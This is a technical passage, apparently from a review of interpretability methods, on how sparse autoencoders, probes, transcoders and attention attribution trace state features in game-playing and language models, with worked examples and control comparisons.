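This study used probes, but its result also applies to SAEs. A dictionary with a perfect feature for each of the 243 facts would do badly on a test of whether its features match the digit in each cell. Placing a 5 fills one cell of the grid, but the update would change three facts, one about a row, one about a column and one about a box. Sudoku is simpler than Othello in that a digit stays where it is unless the solver backtracks.

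A fixed threshold for the probes stopped working as the puzzle was filled in. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained the probes at the end of the starting clues and then applied them later in the solution. As the grid filled up, exact-match accuracy fell towards zero, but AUROC stayed at 1.0. The directions still separated present digits from absent ones, but the cut-off was wrong because many more digits were now present. A feature's threshold may also need to be checked at different stages of a game.

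### How much of the board dictionaries recover

Cao, Hindupur and Ba cite a 2024 report by Huben and colleagues, who found features for only 9 of 180 board values in an Othello model. A feature had to detect a value with an AUROC above 0.9, a standard that linear probes met for all 180. All nine features indicated whether a square was empty, which a model can tell without tracking flips. Changing the SAE's design and using an earlier layer later raised the count to 33.

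Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on a chess model and more than 500 on an Othello model. The chess features included one for a knight on f3 belonging to the player to move, and another for a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. The second feature matches no item in a list of which piece is on which square, so it would not raise a coverage score based on that list. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on researchers' preconceptions about what the model represents.

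Cao, Hindupur and Ba applied these scores to eight types of SAE on Othello-GPT, each with 8,192 features and roughly 180 to 260 active at a time. Reconstruction F1 ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, so the choice of SAE made a large difference even at similar sparsity. In a wider sweep, coverage peaked at about 0.5. The highest possible score was 0.667 rather than 1, because the software divides by 192 properties but scores only the 128 that involve a disc. Averaged over the 128, the best F1 would be about 0.75.

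Huben and colleagues counted features above an AUROC threshold, while the later studies averaged F1, so these figures don't form a single trend. They suggest that some dictionaries contain most of the board, even though many values have no single feature that matches them closely.

Zhang worked in the opposite direction, starting from each feature and fitting a decision tree to describe when it was active. A decision tree is a set of nested yes-or-no tests. These tests drew on about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game, such as which squares are occupied, which discs have just flipped and which moves came before. The table gives the share of features that a tree predicted with an F1 above 0.99.

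| Layer | Transcoder features | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 35.8% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 28.2% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 6.8% |

The transcoders replaced the MLP layers, and the SAEs reconstructed the residual stream. Both left the model's accuracy at predicting legal moves almost unchanged, so poor reconstruction is unlikely to explain the decline.

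Linear probes for the board improved from 79.0% at layer 0 to 98.0% at layer 4, but the share of easily described features fell, and few features at layer 4 had a near-perfect rule. Many of the clear features in early layers concern the transcript instead of the board, such as one that is active until someone plays on square 8. A dictionary full of clearly described features may therefore reveal little about the state that a researcher wants to trace.

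Zhang's F1 scores may also be too high for rare features, because the trees learned from equal numbers of active and inactive positions. Suppose a feature is active at 1% of positions, and a rule correctly flags 99% of the active positions but also flags 1% of the inactive ones. On a balanced sample, its F1 is 0.99. At natural frequencies, about half of its positive predictions are wrong and its F1 falls to 0.66. Features for flips on particular squares are likely to be rare, so their F1 scores should be calculated at natural frequencies.

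Zhang tested some of the matches by changing feature activations in one game. At layer 4, nine transcoder features had rules about an opponent's disc on a particular square. Setting all nine to zero raised the probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc from 0.02% to 7.37%, while changing an unrelated feature had no effect. But the probability of the moves that were legal only because of the disc fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%. The nine features seem to carry part of the square's value, and other features or layers probably carry the rest.

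A label can also match a feature for the wrong reason. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) looked for Othello-GPT features that indicate stable discs, which can never flip again, and found most of these features in layers 2 to 4. The results varied between SAE seeds, and the paper notes that the features may respond to simpler patterns, such as occupied edges or corners. For a corner square, no score could tell a stability feature from an occupancy feature, because a disc in a corner is always stable.

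### Features for the state and features for the change

A feature for an update can look like a feature for the resulting state. A disc that has just flipped is always "theirs", so a feature for D4's flip has perfect precision for "D4 is theirs", and the reconstruction method would give it that label. In the earlier example, its recall for that label would be 0.25, because D4 has just flipped in 100 of the 400 positions where it is theirs. Scoring every feature against both labels distinguishes the two kinds of feature, because a perfect feature for the flip has a precision of 1 for "D4 has just flipped", while a perfect feature for the state has a precision of only 0.25.

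Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for this distinction in Llama 3 70B. The model played a simple game in which it repeatedly chose left or right and received rewards. A standard learning algorithm for such games keeps a value Q for each action in each situation, which estimates the total future reward. After each step, it calculates a temporal-difference error δ and uses it to correct the estimate:

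δ = reward + γ × (best Q in the next situation) − old Q

new Q = old Q + α × δ

Here γ is the weight on future rewards and α is the learning rate. The Q-values are the state, and δ determines how they change. If the old Q is 2, the reward is 0, the best next Q is 5 and γ is 1, then δ is 3. With α = 0.5, the new Q is 3.5. When the estimate is already right, δ is zero even if Q is high, so a feature for δ should behave differently from a feature for Q.

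Demircan and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream after each of the model's 80 blocks and found features that correlated with each quantity. The feature that best matched δ was in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58. Its activation jumped when the model reached an unexpected situation or received an unexpected reward. Setting this feature to zero made the model play worse and less like the learning algorithm. Forcing it to a negative value also weakened the correlations between features in later blocks and the Q-values, as we would expect if the model uses this feature to update the Q-values.

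The evidence for this match is mixed. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variance, and it was the highest of any feature in 80 dictionaries. The intervention is stronger evidence. As a control, removing the feature in block 34 that correlated least with δ didn't make the model's play less like the algorithm's. However, a feature chosen for its low correlation may rarely be active, in which case removing it would do little anyway. A control feature with similar activity would make a fairer comparison. In a second task, where the model predicted another agent's moves around a grid, Demircan and colleagues removed four features with correlations of at least 0.75. Accuracy fell significantly, while removing control features again had little effect.

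In board games, matched pairs of moves isolate a change more cleanly. Cao, Hindupur and Ba collected 1,000 positions where one legal move flips exactly one disc and another leaves that disc alone. Both moves share the same history and player, so the main difference at that square is whether the disc flips. A probe's score for "mine" minus its score for "theirs" differed by 14 logits between the two moves. A researcher could also run the same pairs through an SAE and look for features that differ consistently. The second move still places a disc elsewhere and may flip others, so averaging over many pairs is important.

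They also tried to detect changes without labels, by measuring how far the activation z moves from one token to the next:

step length at move t = ‖z(t) − z(t − 1)‖

A detector for illegal moves compared the length of each step with the usual length at the same point in legal games. It treated a move as suspicious if steps became unusually short, based on the average over that move and the next three relative to the average over the previous four. On raw activations, it detected illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.68. It did best on moves to empty squares that outflanked nothing (0.76) and worst on moves to occupied squares (0.60).

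Measuring the steps between SAE feature activations instead raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75 with a gated SAE, the best of the eight types. A probe trained on labelled legal and illegal moves reached 0.94, so the unsupervised measure misses much of the available information. Step length also combines every change in the activation, including those caused by the new token, and the score depends partly on the three moves that follow. This correlation suggests that features preserve some information about how the game is changing, but it doesn't identify a feature or component that applies the rules.

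### Comparing trained models with untrained ones

A match may reflect the input more than anything the transformer has learned. Abdullah X (2026) tested this in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* with hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes with fixed probabilities and each state produces visible symbols with its own probabilities. Small two-layer transformers learned to predict sequences from a process with four states and six symbols. X sorted their activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the states, and counted how often one cluster followed another to estimate the transition probabilities.

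The table shows the KL divergence between each estimate and the true probabilities, where zero means an exact match. The symbols reveal the state fairly clearly in the easy case and barely at all in the hard one.

| Source of the estimate | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer, raw activations | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Trained transformer, SAE features | 0.117 | 0.258 | 0.416 |
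| Untrained transformer, raw activations | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Shuffled states | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |

In the easy case, the untrained model did almost as well as the trained one, so the trained model's wide margin over the shuffled control is weak evidence for a learned state. Three of the four states produce one particular symbol more than 70% of the time, so even random weights preserve enough of the input to separate the states. Training gave a clear improvement only in the medium case, and the SAE lost about three-quarters of it.

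This is weak evidence against SAEs in general, because the dictionary had only 128 features and was trained for two passes over 480 short sequences. The clustering also assigns each activation to a single state, whereas the best possible predictor would keep a probability for every state.

X trained probes to predict those ideal probabilities. In the medium case, a probe that saw only the last four symbols had an error of 0.011, while a probe on the trained transformer's activations had an error of 0.025. Being able to read the state from activations is therefore not enough to show that the transformer computed it.

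The same problem affects SAEs on language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to judge where the feature was active. The scores, which measured how accurate these judgments were, were similar for trained and random models in many settings. But features from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

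Comparing against a model with random weights should be more informative when the labels depend on changes to the state. Heap and colleagues note that in earlier work on chess, SAEs recovered considerably more structure from a trained model than from one with random weights. For this test in Othello, "C4 is empty" would be a poor label because it depends only on whether the token for C4 has appeared. A much better label would be "D4 is theirs", scored at positions where D4 has flipped at least once.

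Another control keeps the trained transformer but limits what the SAE can learn. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes experiments that froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or kept the decoder close to them. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When a probe could use only one feature, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. But an SAE with a frozen decoder did much worse than a fully trained one when researchers used its features to control a model's behaviour in a sentence-completion task. Interventions can therefore reveal differences that descriptions and probes miss.

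Each control for a feature matched to "D4 is theirs" addresses a different alternative explanation:

| Control | What a similar score would suggest |
|---|---|
| A classifier that always predicts "theirs" | The value is common enough to produce the score |
| Boards from other games at the same move number | The feature follows the stage of the game, or the search found a chance match |
| A simple classifier that sees only the last few moves | Recent tokens reveal the value without a stored state |
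| An SAE on the same transformer with random weights | The match doesn't depend on what the transformer learned |
| An SAE with a frozen random decoder on the trained transformer | The match doesn't depend on the directions the SAE learned |

For a fair comparison, each control needs the same search over features and thresholds as the original match, and each control SAE needs the same dictionary size, sparsity and training data.

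## Tracing a state feature to the layers and attention heads that write it

A feature that passes these controls tracks the state, but several components may have written it to the residual stream. The residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs, so researchers can split the feature's value into a contribution from each component. They can trace an attention head's contribution further back, to the tokens the head attended to and the features active at those tokens.

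### Adding up the writes

If an SAE reads the residual stream and w is the feature's encoder direction, the feature's value before the threshold is:

value = w · embedding + w · (write 1) + w · (write 2) + … + bias

Calculating these terms is called direct attribution. The table uses invented numbers for a feature that means "D4 is theirs" after layer 1 of a small Othello model. It compares a move that flips D4 with another legal move from the same position that leaves D4 unchanged.

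| Term | Move flips D4 | Move leaves D4 alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Attention, layer 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| MLP, layer 0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Attention, layer 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| MLP, layer 1 | 2.0 | −0.6 | 2.6 |
| Encoder bias | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Value before the threshold | 3.0 | −0.4 | 3.4 |

With a ReLU encoder, the feature's activation is 3.0 after the first move and zero after the second. The layer 0 MLP makes the second-largest contribution when D4 flips, but it contributes almost as much when D4 doesn't, so it has little to do with the flip. The layer 1 MLP accounts for 2.6 of the 3.4 difference. So attributing the difference between matched inputs is more informative than attributing a single activation.

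The terms add up exactly only before the threshold is applied. If this were a JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 2, removing the layer 1 attention write would lower the value from 3.0 to 1.8 and turn the feature off, although that write supplied only 1.2 of the 3.0.

The encoder direction can also give misleading credit, because it serves to distinguish the feature from others in the dictionary. In the earlier absorption example, the general feature "D4 is theirs" had the encoder direction g − s, where s stood for "D4 was just flipped". A component that wrote s would get negative credit for "D4 is theirs", even though the flip made it true. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) uses the decoder direction instead, and uses the encoder only to estimate activations. However, dot products with the decoder direction don't add up to the activation,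 because decoder directions overlap. If the two calculations point to different components, the researcher should look for overlapping features before trusting either.

### Freezing layer normalisation

The sum above needs no correction if the SAE reads the raw residual stream. Tracing a component's write back to its own inputs does, because each attention and MLP block reads a normalised copy of the stream:

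LN(x) = gain × (x − mean of x) / σ + bias

Here σ is the standard deviation of the vector's coordinates. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by the gain are linear operations, so they can apply to each write separately, but σ depends on all the writes together. He et al. fix σ at its value for the input they study, so they can assign a share to every earlier write.

The shares omit any effect a component has through σ. Suppose two components write 6 and 2 along some direction and σ is 4, so their shares after normalisation are 1.5 and 0.5, for a total of 2. A third component writes a large vector that contributes nothing along this direction, but without it σ would be 2 and the total would be 4. The third component therefore has a share of zero even though it halves the total.

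### New features and features carried forward

Direct attribution may identify a component several layers back whose output has remained in the residual stream. To find where a feature first appears, researchers compare sparse autoencoder dictionaries from successive points in the model.

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) traces a feature in the residual stream after a layer by comparing its decoder direction with every decoder direction in three other SAEs. These are trained on the residual stream before the layer, the layer's attention output and its MLP output. The feature with the highest cosine similarity in each SAE suggests where the original feature came from.

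| Close match in the stream before the layer | Close match in the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Carried forward |
| Yes | Yes | Already present, then processed by the layer |
| No | Yes | New in this layer |
| No | No | Unexplained |

The comparison uses only the SAEs' weights, so it needs no text. To check it, Laptev and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on web pages, children's stories, mathematics and Python code, and recorded which matches were active at the same token as the feature. Similarity predicted joint activation well. After layer 18, fewer features had an active match only in the MLP output and more had one only in the earlier residual stream, which suggests that the last layers create few new features.

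Laptev and colleagues also removed a matched feature from the activations to see whether the later feature turned off. Removing the closest match turned it off more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. Removing one match had less effect when others were also active, so a feature with several sources can stay active after losing one. Few features had an active match in the attention output, but the researchers suspect that their attention SAEs may be partly responsible, so the method could understate attention's role.

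In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared activations instead of directions. They ran GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens and counted a feature as passed through if its activations correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of some feature in the next layer. By this measure, a feature for panic persisted from layer 0 to layer 5. But more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80% did so in later layers.

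Their other measures can suggest how a layer combines features. One of these, "necessity", is the share of a later feature's activations in which an earlier feature was also active. A layer 2 feature for Estonia almost never fired unless two layer 1 features did, one for the Baltic region and one mainly for place names. In a state update, a feature for "D4 has just flipped" might likewise fire only when features for "C4 was just played" and "D4 was white" both do. This pattern doesn't prove that the layer combined the earlier features, and Balcells and colleagues found that the correlation between two features was only weakly related to the effect of removing the earlier one.

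The two studies disagree about cosine similarity, which Balcells and colleagues found less useful on its own. The studies used different models and SAEs, so the disagreement may not be about the method. Either way, a missing match is weak evidence that a layer created a feature, because two SAEs can learn quite different features even from the same activations, as Paulo and Belrose showed.

For state updates, a more serious problem is that the same feature can exist before and after the layer that changes it. "D4 is theirs" might have almost the same direction in both dictionaries, so this method would classify it as carried forward or processed. On a move that flips D4, however, the layer turns the feature from off to on. The method can't detect this change because it compares weights, which are the same for every token. To find the update, the researcher needs to measure the residual stream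 at that token along one fixed direction, before and after each block.

### From a head's write to a source token

If direct attribution points to an attention head, the OV path shows what the head copied and from where. The head's write is the sum of a(i, j) · x(j) · W_OV over the source positions j, and an SAE or a set of dictionaries approximates each x(j) as a sum of terms f_k(j)d_k, one for each feature, plus a bias. Taking the dot product with w gives the contribution of feature k at token j:

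contribution = a(i, j) × f_k(j) × (d_k W_OV · w)

The researcher applies the frozen normalisation to d_k before using the formula. The first factor is how much the head attended to the token, and the second is how active the source feature was at that token. The last factor depends only on the weights and measures how strongly the head turns source feature k into the target feature.

Suppose a story has put a peach in Box 1, and a head at the end of the question writes a feature that predicts "peach". The largest contributions might be:

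| Source token | Source feature | Attention | Activation | Weight factor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| peach | The word "peach" | 0.7 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.40 |
| peach | Fruit | 0.7 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| apple | Fruit | 0.2 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

Once the analyst has traced the feature to a head, a source token and an earlier feature, they can repeat the procedure on the earlier feature. He and colleagues use a separate dictionary for each block's output, so a source feature's label also identifies the block that wrote it. The calculation uses only activations from an ordinary run of the model, so it avoids a problem with patching, which can put the model in a state it would never normally reach. He and colleagues present the method as an efficient alternative to removing features and don't claim that it is better overall.

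Tracing across several layers at once is much harder because a signal can pass through a different head in each. With 12 heads per layer, a signal crossing three attention layers can pass through one head or bypass the heads at each layer, giving 13³ = 2,197 possible routes, even before counting the tokens it could stop at. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and attributing only between neighbouring layers. Each link then has a part that came through attention, a part that came through the MLP and a part that stayed in the stream. They split the attention part by head to get "head loadings":

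loading of head h = a_h(i, j) × f_source × f_target × (d_source W_OV,h · d_target)

This choice makes MLPs harder to trace because the links through them are no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues accepted this difficulty because the alternatives they tried accumulated more reconstruction error from layer to layer.

A link between two features may be spread across many heads. Multitoken transcoders, described in a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, account for this by giving each feature its own weighted combination of heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changed the model, training a version of GPT-2 to use fewer attention connections. Explaining 90% of a link between features then took, on average, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs than in the original model. However, the mechanism in the retrained model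 may differ from the one a researcher set out to find.

### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

An SAE trained on the attention layer itself gives a more direct link between features and heads. In the SAEs that Kissane and colleagues trained, each feature's encoder and decoder directions have a segment for each head. The lengths of the decoder segments give each head's usual share of the feature:

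share of head h = length of segment h / sum of all segment lengths

If the segments for three heads have lengths 3, 1 and 0, their shares are 75%, 25% and 0%. The analyst can use the encoder segments to find which heads were responsible on a particular input. If zₕ is the output of head h and wₕ is its encoder segment, the value before the threshold is w₁·z₁ + w₂·z₂ + … plus a bias. If the analyst keeps the attention weights fixed, each head's term can be split further by source token.

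Kissane and colleagues used the decoder shares to inspect the ten features most closely linked to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. They estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. It is therefore risky to label a head as one that updates the state, even if it does so in every example the researcher has studied.

The features were easier to interpret. In samples of 30 per layer, about 80% had a clear meaning. One feature in a two-layer model predicted "board" when "board" had followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, such as "black" after an earlier "blackboard". A search of a million tokens found only 68 places that fitted this pattern without activating the feature, and "board" was a poor prediction in those places. The three most common families were features for repeated sequences (like this one), local context and broader topic. All three move earlier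 information to a new position, so among the four roles in handling a state, they are closer to copying it than to changing it.

The same method can trace an attention feature back through earlier attention layers to the input tokens. It stops at MLPs, because their nonlinearity prevents simply splitting their output into contributions from each input. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) replaces the MLPs with transcoders so that tracing can continue through them. It first traces the OV paths through the whole model, then examines the QK paths only for the heads that matter.

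### Why the head attended there

The OV formula takes the attention weight as given. If the state determines which token a head selects, as with the pointer heads in swap tasks, then the OV path will show the right object arriving without explaining how the model chose it. The QK path determines that choice by giving each source token a score:

score(i, j) = x(i) · W_QK · x(j)ᵀ / √d

Here d is the dimension of the head's queries and keys. Replacing both x(i) and x(j) with their features turns the score into a sum over pairs:

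score(i, j) ≈ Σₖ Σₘ f_k(i) × f_m(j) × (d_k W_QK d_mᵀ / √d) + bias terms

Each pair has one feature at the attending position (the query side) and one at the position it attends to (the key side). *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that the last factor depends only on the weights, so it measures a potential interaction that matters only when both features are active. The bias terms capture a head's general tendencies. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, Kamath and colleagues found heads that tended to attend to names regardless of which features were active on the query side.

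Their clearest example of why the QK path matters is a yes-or-no question. Asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, the model answers yes, and if "yellow" becomes "red", it answers no. Tracing the OV path led to fairly similar features on the word "banana" in both cases, which didn't explain the different answers. Different heads carried the information in each case. The combination of yellow and banana raised the scores of one set of heads and lowered those of another, while red and banana had the opposite effect. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from yes to no.

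A model could update a state in a similar way, with an old value and an event jointly determining which head attends. Analyzing only the OV path would then miss the step that combines them. Kamath and colleagues don't yet include an example of state tracking, but they list it among the applications they want to study next.

The interventions also had to cover a surprisingly large number of heads. Stopping the model from completing "Aunt" with a name from earlier in the text required removing a feature from the key side of roughly 3–10% of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the other heads' attention patterns were held fixed, which suggests that other heads normally compensate for the removal. The method also doesn't fully account for position, because many models use rotary embeddings, which make an attention score depend on the distance between tokens in a way that the features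 in the residual stream don't show.

### What softmax hides

A score is not an attention weight. Softmax converts all of a head's scores at a position into weights that add up to one:

a(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))

Suppose a head gives tokens A, B and C scores of 4, 2 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If B's score rises to 5, the weight on A falls to 0.27, although A's score has not changed. A pair of features that adds 3 to every token's score has no effect on the weights, even if it is the largest term in the decomposition. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains individual scores but not their relative strength. Kamath and colleagues calculate the scores for every token, including negative contributions, but still have to look for the important competitors by hand.

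A partial solution is to decompose relative attention, which is the score for one token minus the average score for the others. In the example, A's relative attention is 4 − 1 = 3, and it falls to 1.5 when B's score rises to 5. Relative attention is still a sum of contributions from feature pairs, because it is computed by adding and subtracting scores. A pair that adds the same amount to every score cancels out. But relative attention doesn't determine the attention weight. Scores of 4, 1 and 1 also give A a relative attention of 3, but its weight is 0.91 instead of the 0.87 in the example.

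*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) decomposed relative attention using directions taken from each head's weights. In a small artificial model, a few terms explained relative attention only when the features the head was meant to match were present. For heads in Pythia that help identify which of two people a sentence refers to, the number of terms needed generally fell during training, as expected if the heads were learning to match particular features.

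Other methods also do this step without an SAE. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space that queries and keys share into small subspaces with recognisable meanings. A head attends strongly when the query and key line up within one of them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weights, rather than the activations, into pieces and writes the attention score as a sum over pairs of pieces. These methods provide different units to interpret, but an explanation of a single score still leaves out the other tokens' scores, which also affect how much attention a token gets.

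### Heads that build a map of a maze

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) traced state features to heads in two independent ways and compared the results. They trained six-layer transformers to solve single-solution mazes on grids of up to 7 by 7 cells. The input lists the connections between neighbouring cells in random order, with a semicolon after each, followed by the start and the target. The model must then output the path between them.

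The two models studied are nicknamed Stan and Terry. Stan has eight attention heads per layer and a learned vector for each position in the text, and it solved 96.6% of the mazes. Terry has four heads per layer and rotary position embeddings, and it solved 94.3%.

Spies and colleagues began with the attention patterns. Three of Stan's first-layer heads and all four of Terry's attended from each semicolon to the token one or three places back. Those positions hold the two cells that the preceding connection joins, so the heads seemed to be gathering each connection at its semicolon. In Stan, one head attended more to cells whose coordinates add up to an even number, and the other two mainly to cells with an odd sum. Neighbouring cells always have one even sum and one odd, so the heads could divide the two cells of each connection between them.

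The weights supported this account. Stan's heads wrote larger vectors for the cells they attended to more. The match between the semicolon's query and the cells' keys followed the same pattern of even and odd cells, and the position vectors accounted for the stronger attention to positions one and three places back.

For separate evidence, Spies and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream after the first layer and used decision trees to find the features that indicated each connection. Terry had a single feature for each connection. Stan represented each connection with a specific feature and a general one that was active for all connections, and a second SAE trained on Stan found the same arrangement. Looking for only one feature per connection would have missed part of Stan's representation.

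To compare the two lines of evidence, the researchers calculated what Stan's three heads should write for each connection:

predicted write = Σ over heads and cells of attention × (cell embedding · W_OV)

These vectors closely matched the SAE's directions only after the researchers combined each specific feature with −0.6 times the general one. They chose that coefficient to maximise the similarity, so the agreement is somewhat less impressive than it looks. But a single coefficient could hardly have produced a separate match for each connection.

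Head patching gave stronger evidence because it didn't require the directions to match. Spies and colleagues replaced one head's output at the semicolon after a connection with that head's average output over examples without the connection, then measured the change in the SAE feature. The measurement also included any processing by the first MLP, since the SAE reads the residual stream after that MLP. In Stan, the features for different parts of the maze depended on different heads, as the attention analysis suggested. Patching Terry's heads also changed the features, but there was no clear match between particular heads and particular parts of the maze.

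Finally, they changed the features to see whether the model's path changed accordingly. To add a connection, they set its feature to its highest observed value at every semicolon. To remove one, they set the feature to zero. They tested each connection in 200 mazes and counted a success when the model behaved as if the connection had been added or removed. Adding connections worked better than removing them.

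The evidence for that asymmetry comes only from Terry. Removal always failed in Stan too, but for a different reason, because the test required mazes with more connections than Stan could handle in its input. Adding connections worked in 35% of cases for Stan, even though Stan would have failed if the extra connections had been in the input.

Spies and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. The position of the intervention may also matter, because they changed the features only at the semicolons, and later heads could still attend to the original cell tokens. Removing a connection may require erasing every copy of its signal, while adding one requires only a single strong signal.

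The study demonstrates well how to trace features to heads, but the heads it identifies don't update a state in the strict sense, because the maze never changes and what a head writes for a connection doesn't depend on earlier connections. The heads record individual connections, which later layers can combine to find a path.

### Following grammatical number from noun to verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) followed a feature through more of the network in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. They trained SAEs on every attention and MLP output in Pythia-70M, a small six-layer language model, and looked for features that distinguished singular subjects from plural ones. For example, a model should continue "The dogs that the woman sees" with a plural verb such as "are", to agree with "dogs".

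To measure the link between an earlier and a later feature, they swapped the earlier feature's value between matched singular and plural sentences:

strength = (later feature after the swap − its original value) / (its value in the other sentence − its original value)

A strength of 1 means the earlier feature accounts for the whole difference. One feature in the first MLP layer's output marked plural nouns. Setting it to its value in singular sentences moved a plural-verb feature in the last attention layer 75% of the way to that feature's usual value in such sentences. A single head accounted for 56% of this link.

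They also trained SAEs on the values, queries and keys of individual heads. The SAEs for values, the vectors that a head copies, were useful. In sentences like the one above, a single value feature carried more than half of the effect for about 54% of the links. The query and key SAEs were not useful. Removing one of their features from the important head's query cut the link by more than half in 11.04% of cases, while removing a random direction did so in 11.62%. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by projecting residual-stream features through W_QK instead of training a dictionary on the queries and keys.

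An intervention alone can't identify the source of a behaviour. For example, adding one MLP feature at the end of the sentence strongly promoted plural verbs. In ordinary sentences, however, that feature followed the nearer noun ("woman") instead of the subject ("dogs"), so the model wasn't using it for this kind of agreement.

Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that adding and removing a feature had unequal effects. The table gives the results for the strongest plural feature in each model's embedding on sentences with this structure. Each result is the share of the gap between singular and plural verb preferences that adding or removing the feature accounted for.

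| Model | Removing the plural feature | Adding the plural feature |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.69 |

They argue that the models treat singular as the default and mark only the plural. Removing the mark would then restore the default, while adding one of several plural features might produce only a partial plural. This explanation fits Pythia, where eight embedding features affected the verb in these sentences, better than Gemma, where one feature dominated. The result for Pythia and Gemma is the reverse of what Spies and colleagues found in mazes, so a component that writes a state feature could look unimportant if a researcher only added the feature or only removed it.

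## Tracing a state feature through MLP layers

Fixing the attention weights makes attribution through a head a simple sum, but in an MLP layer, the nonlinearity makes the effect of one earlier feature depend on which others are active.

A state update often depends on several conditions holding together. When Black opens on C4 in Othello, D4 flips because C4 has just received a black disc, D4 was white and E4 is black. In a plain sum, each condition would add the same amount whether or not the others held. A neuron can instead compute an AND. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1. Removing either condition lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each seems responsible for all of it, and the two effects add up to 2 although the output was only 1.

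Researchers trace a state feature through an MLP layer by making the layer linear for one input, training a sparse replacement for it, or following its neurons individually.

### Fixing each neuron's gate

He and colleagues use a method they call approximate direct contribution. Common activation functions have the form u × σ(u), where u is the neuron's input and σ(u) acts as a gate. For ReLU, the gate is 1 if u is positive and 0 otherwise. The method keeps every gate at its value for the input under study and treats the rest of the layer as linear:

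contribution of feature k = w · W_out[(W_in f_k d_k) × σ(W_in x)]

Here x is the layer's whole input, and f_k d_k is feature k's contribution to it. W_in and W_out are the layer's two matrices, and w is the encoder direction of the MLP feature to be explained. Because σ multiplies each neuron separately, the result can also be split by neuron.

In the AND example, the gate is open when both conditions hold. The method credits 1 to a, 1 to b and −1 to the bias, which add up to the correct total of 1. These credits describe what passed through the open neuron, but they can't be used to predict what would happen without a, because the gate would then close.

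To check the method, He and colleagues compared it with direct patching, which removes one earlier feature from the layer's input and recalculates the layer. They took the three most active features in each of six MLP layers on ten inputs, 180 in all, and listed the five largest contributors to each feature under both methods. The average overlap, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.68. Two lists of five that share four features have an overlap of 4/6, or about 0.67.

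The method fails when a feature acts by switching a neuron off. This can happen in an OR gate such as:

c = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

The neuron is active by default and holds c at 0. Either condition silences it.

| a | b | c | Credit to a with the gate fixed | Fall in c if a is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the gate is closed, the method attributes everything to the constant. He et al. suspect an OR gate in one feature that their method attributed mainly to the bias terms of two earlier dictionaries. Patching one feature at a time finds the cause in the top row but, like attribution, misses it in the bottom row.

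Othello could easily produce such gates, because D4 can flip along any of four lines. A single move flips it along only one of them, so patching should reveal which condition applied, even where the fixed gate hides it. A bias that seems to be the main cause of a state feature is worth checking with a patch.

### Replacing the layer with a transcoder

Approximate direct contribution explains one input at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this limitation with a feature for Polish surnames that activates another feature after an MLP. Patching on one input doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish ones always do, because the link runs through many neurons whose gates change with the input.

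A transcoder avoids this by replacing the layer with a wider one in which few units are active at a time:

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec · z + b_dec

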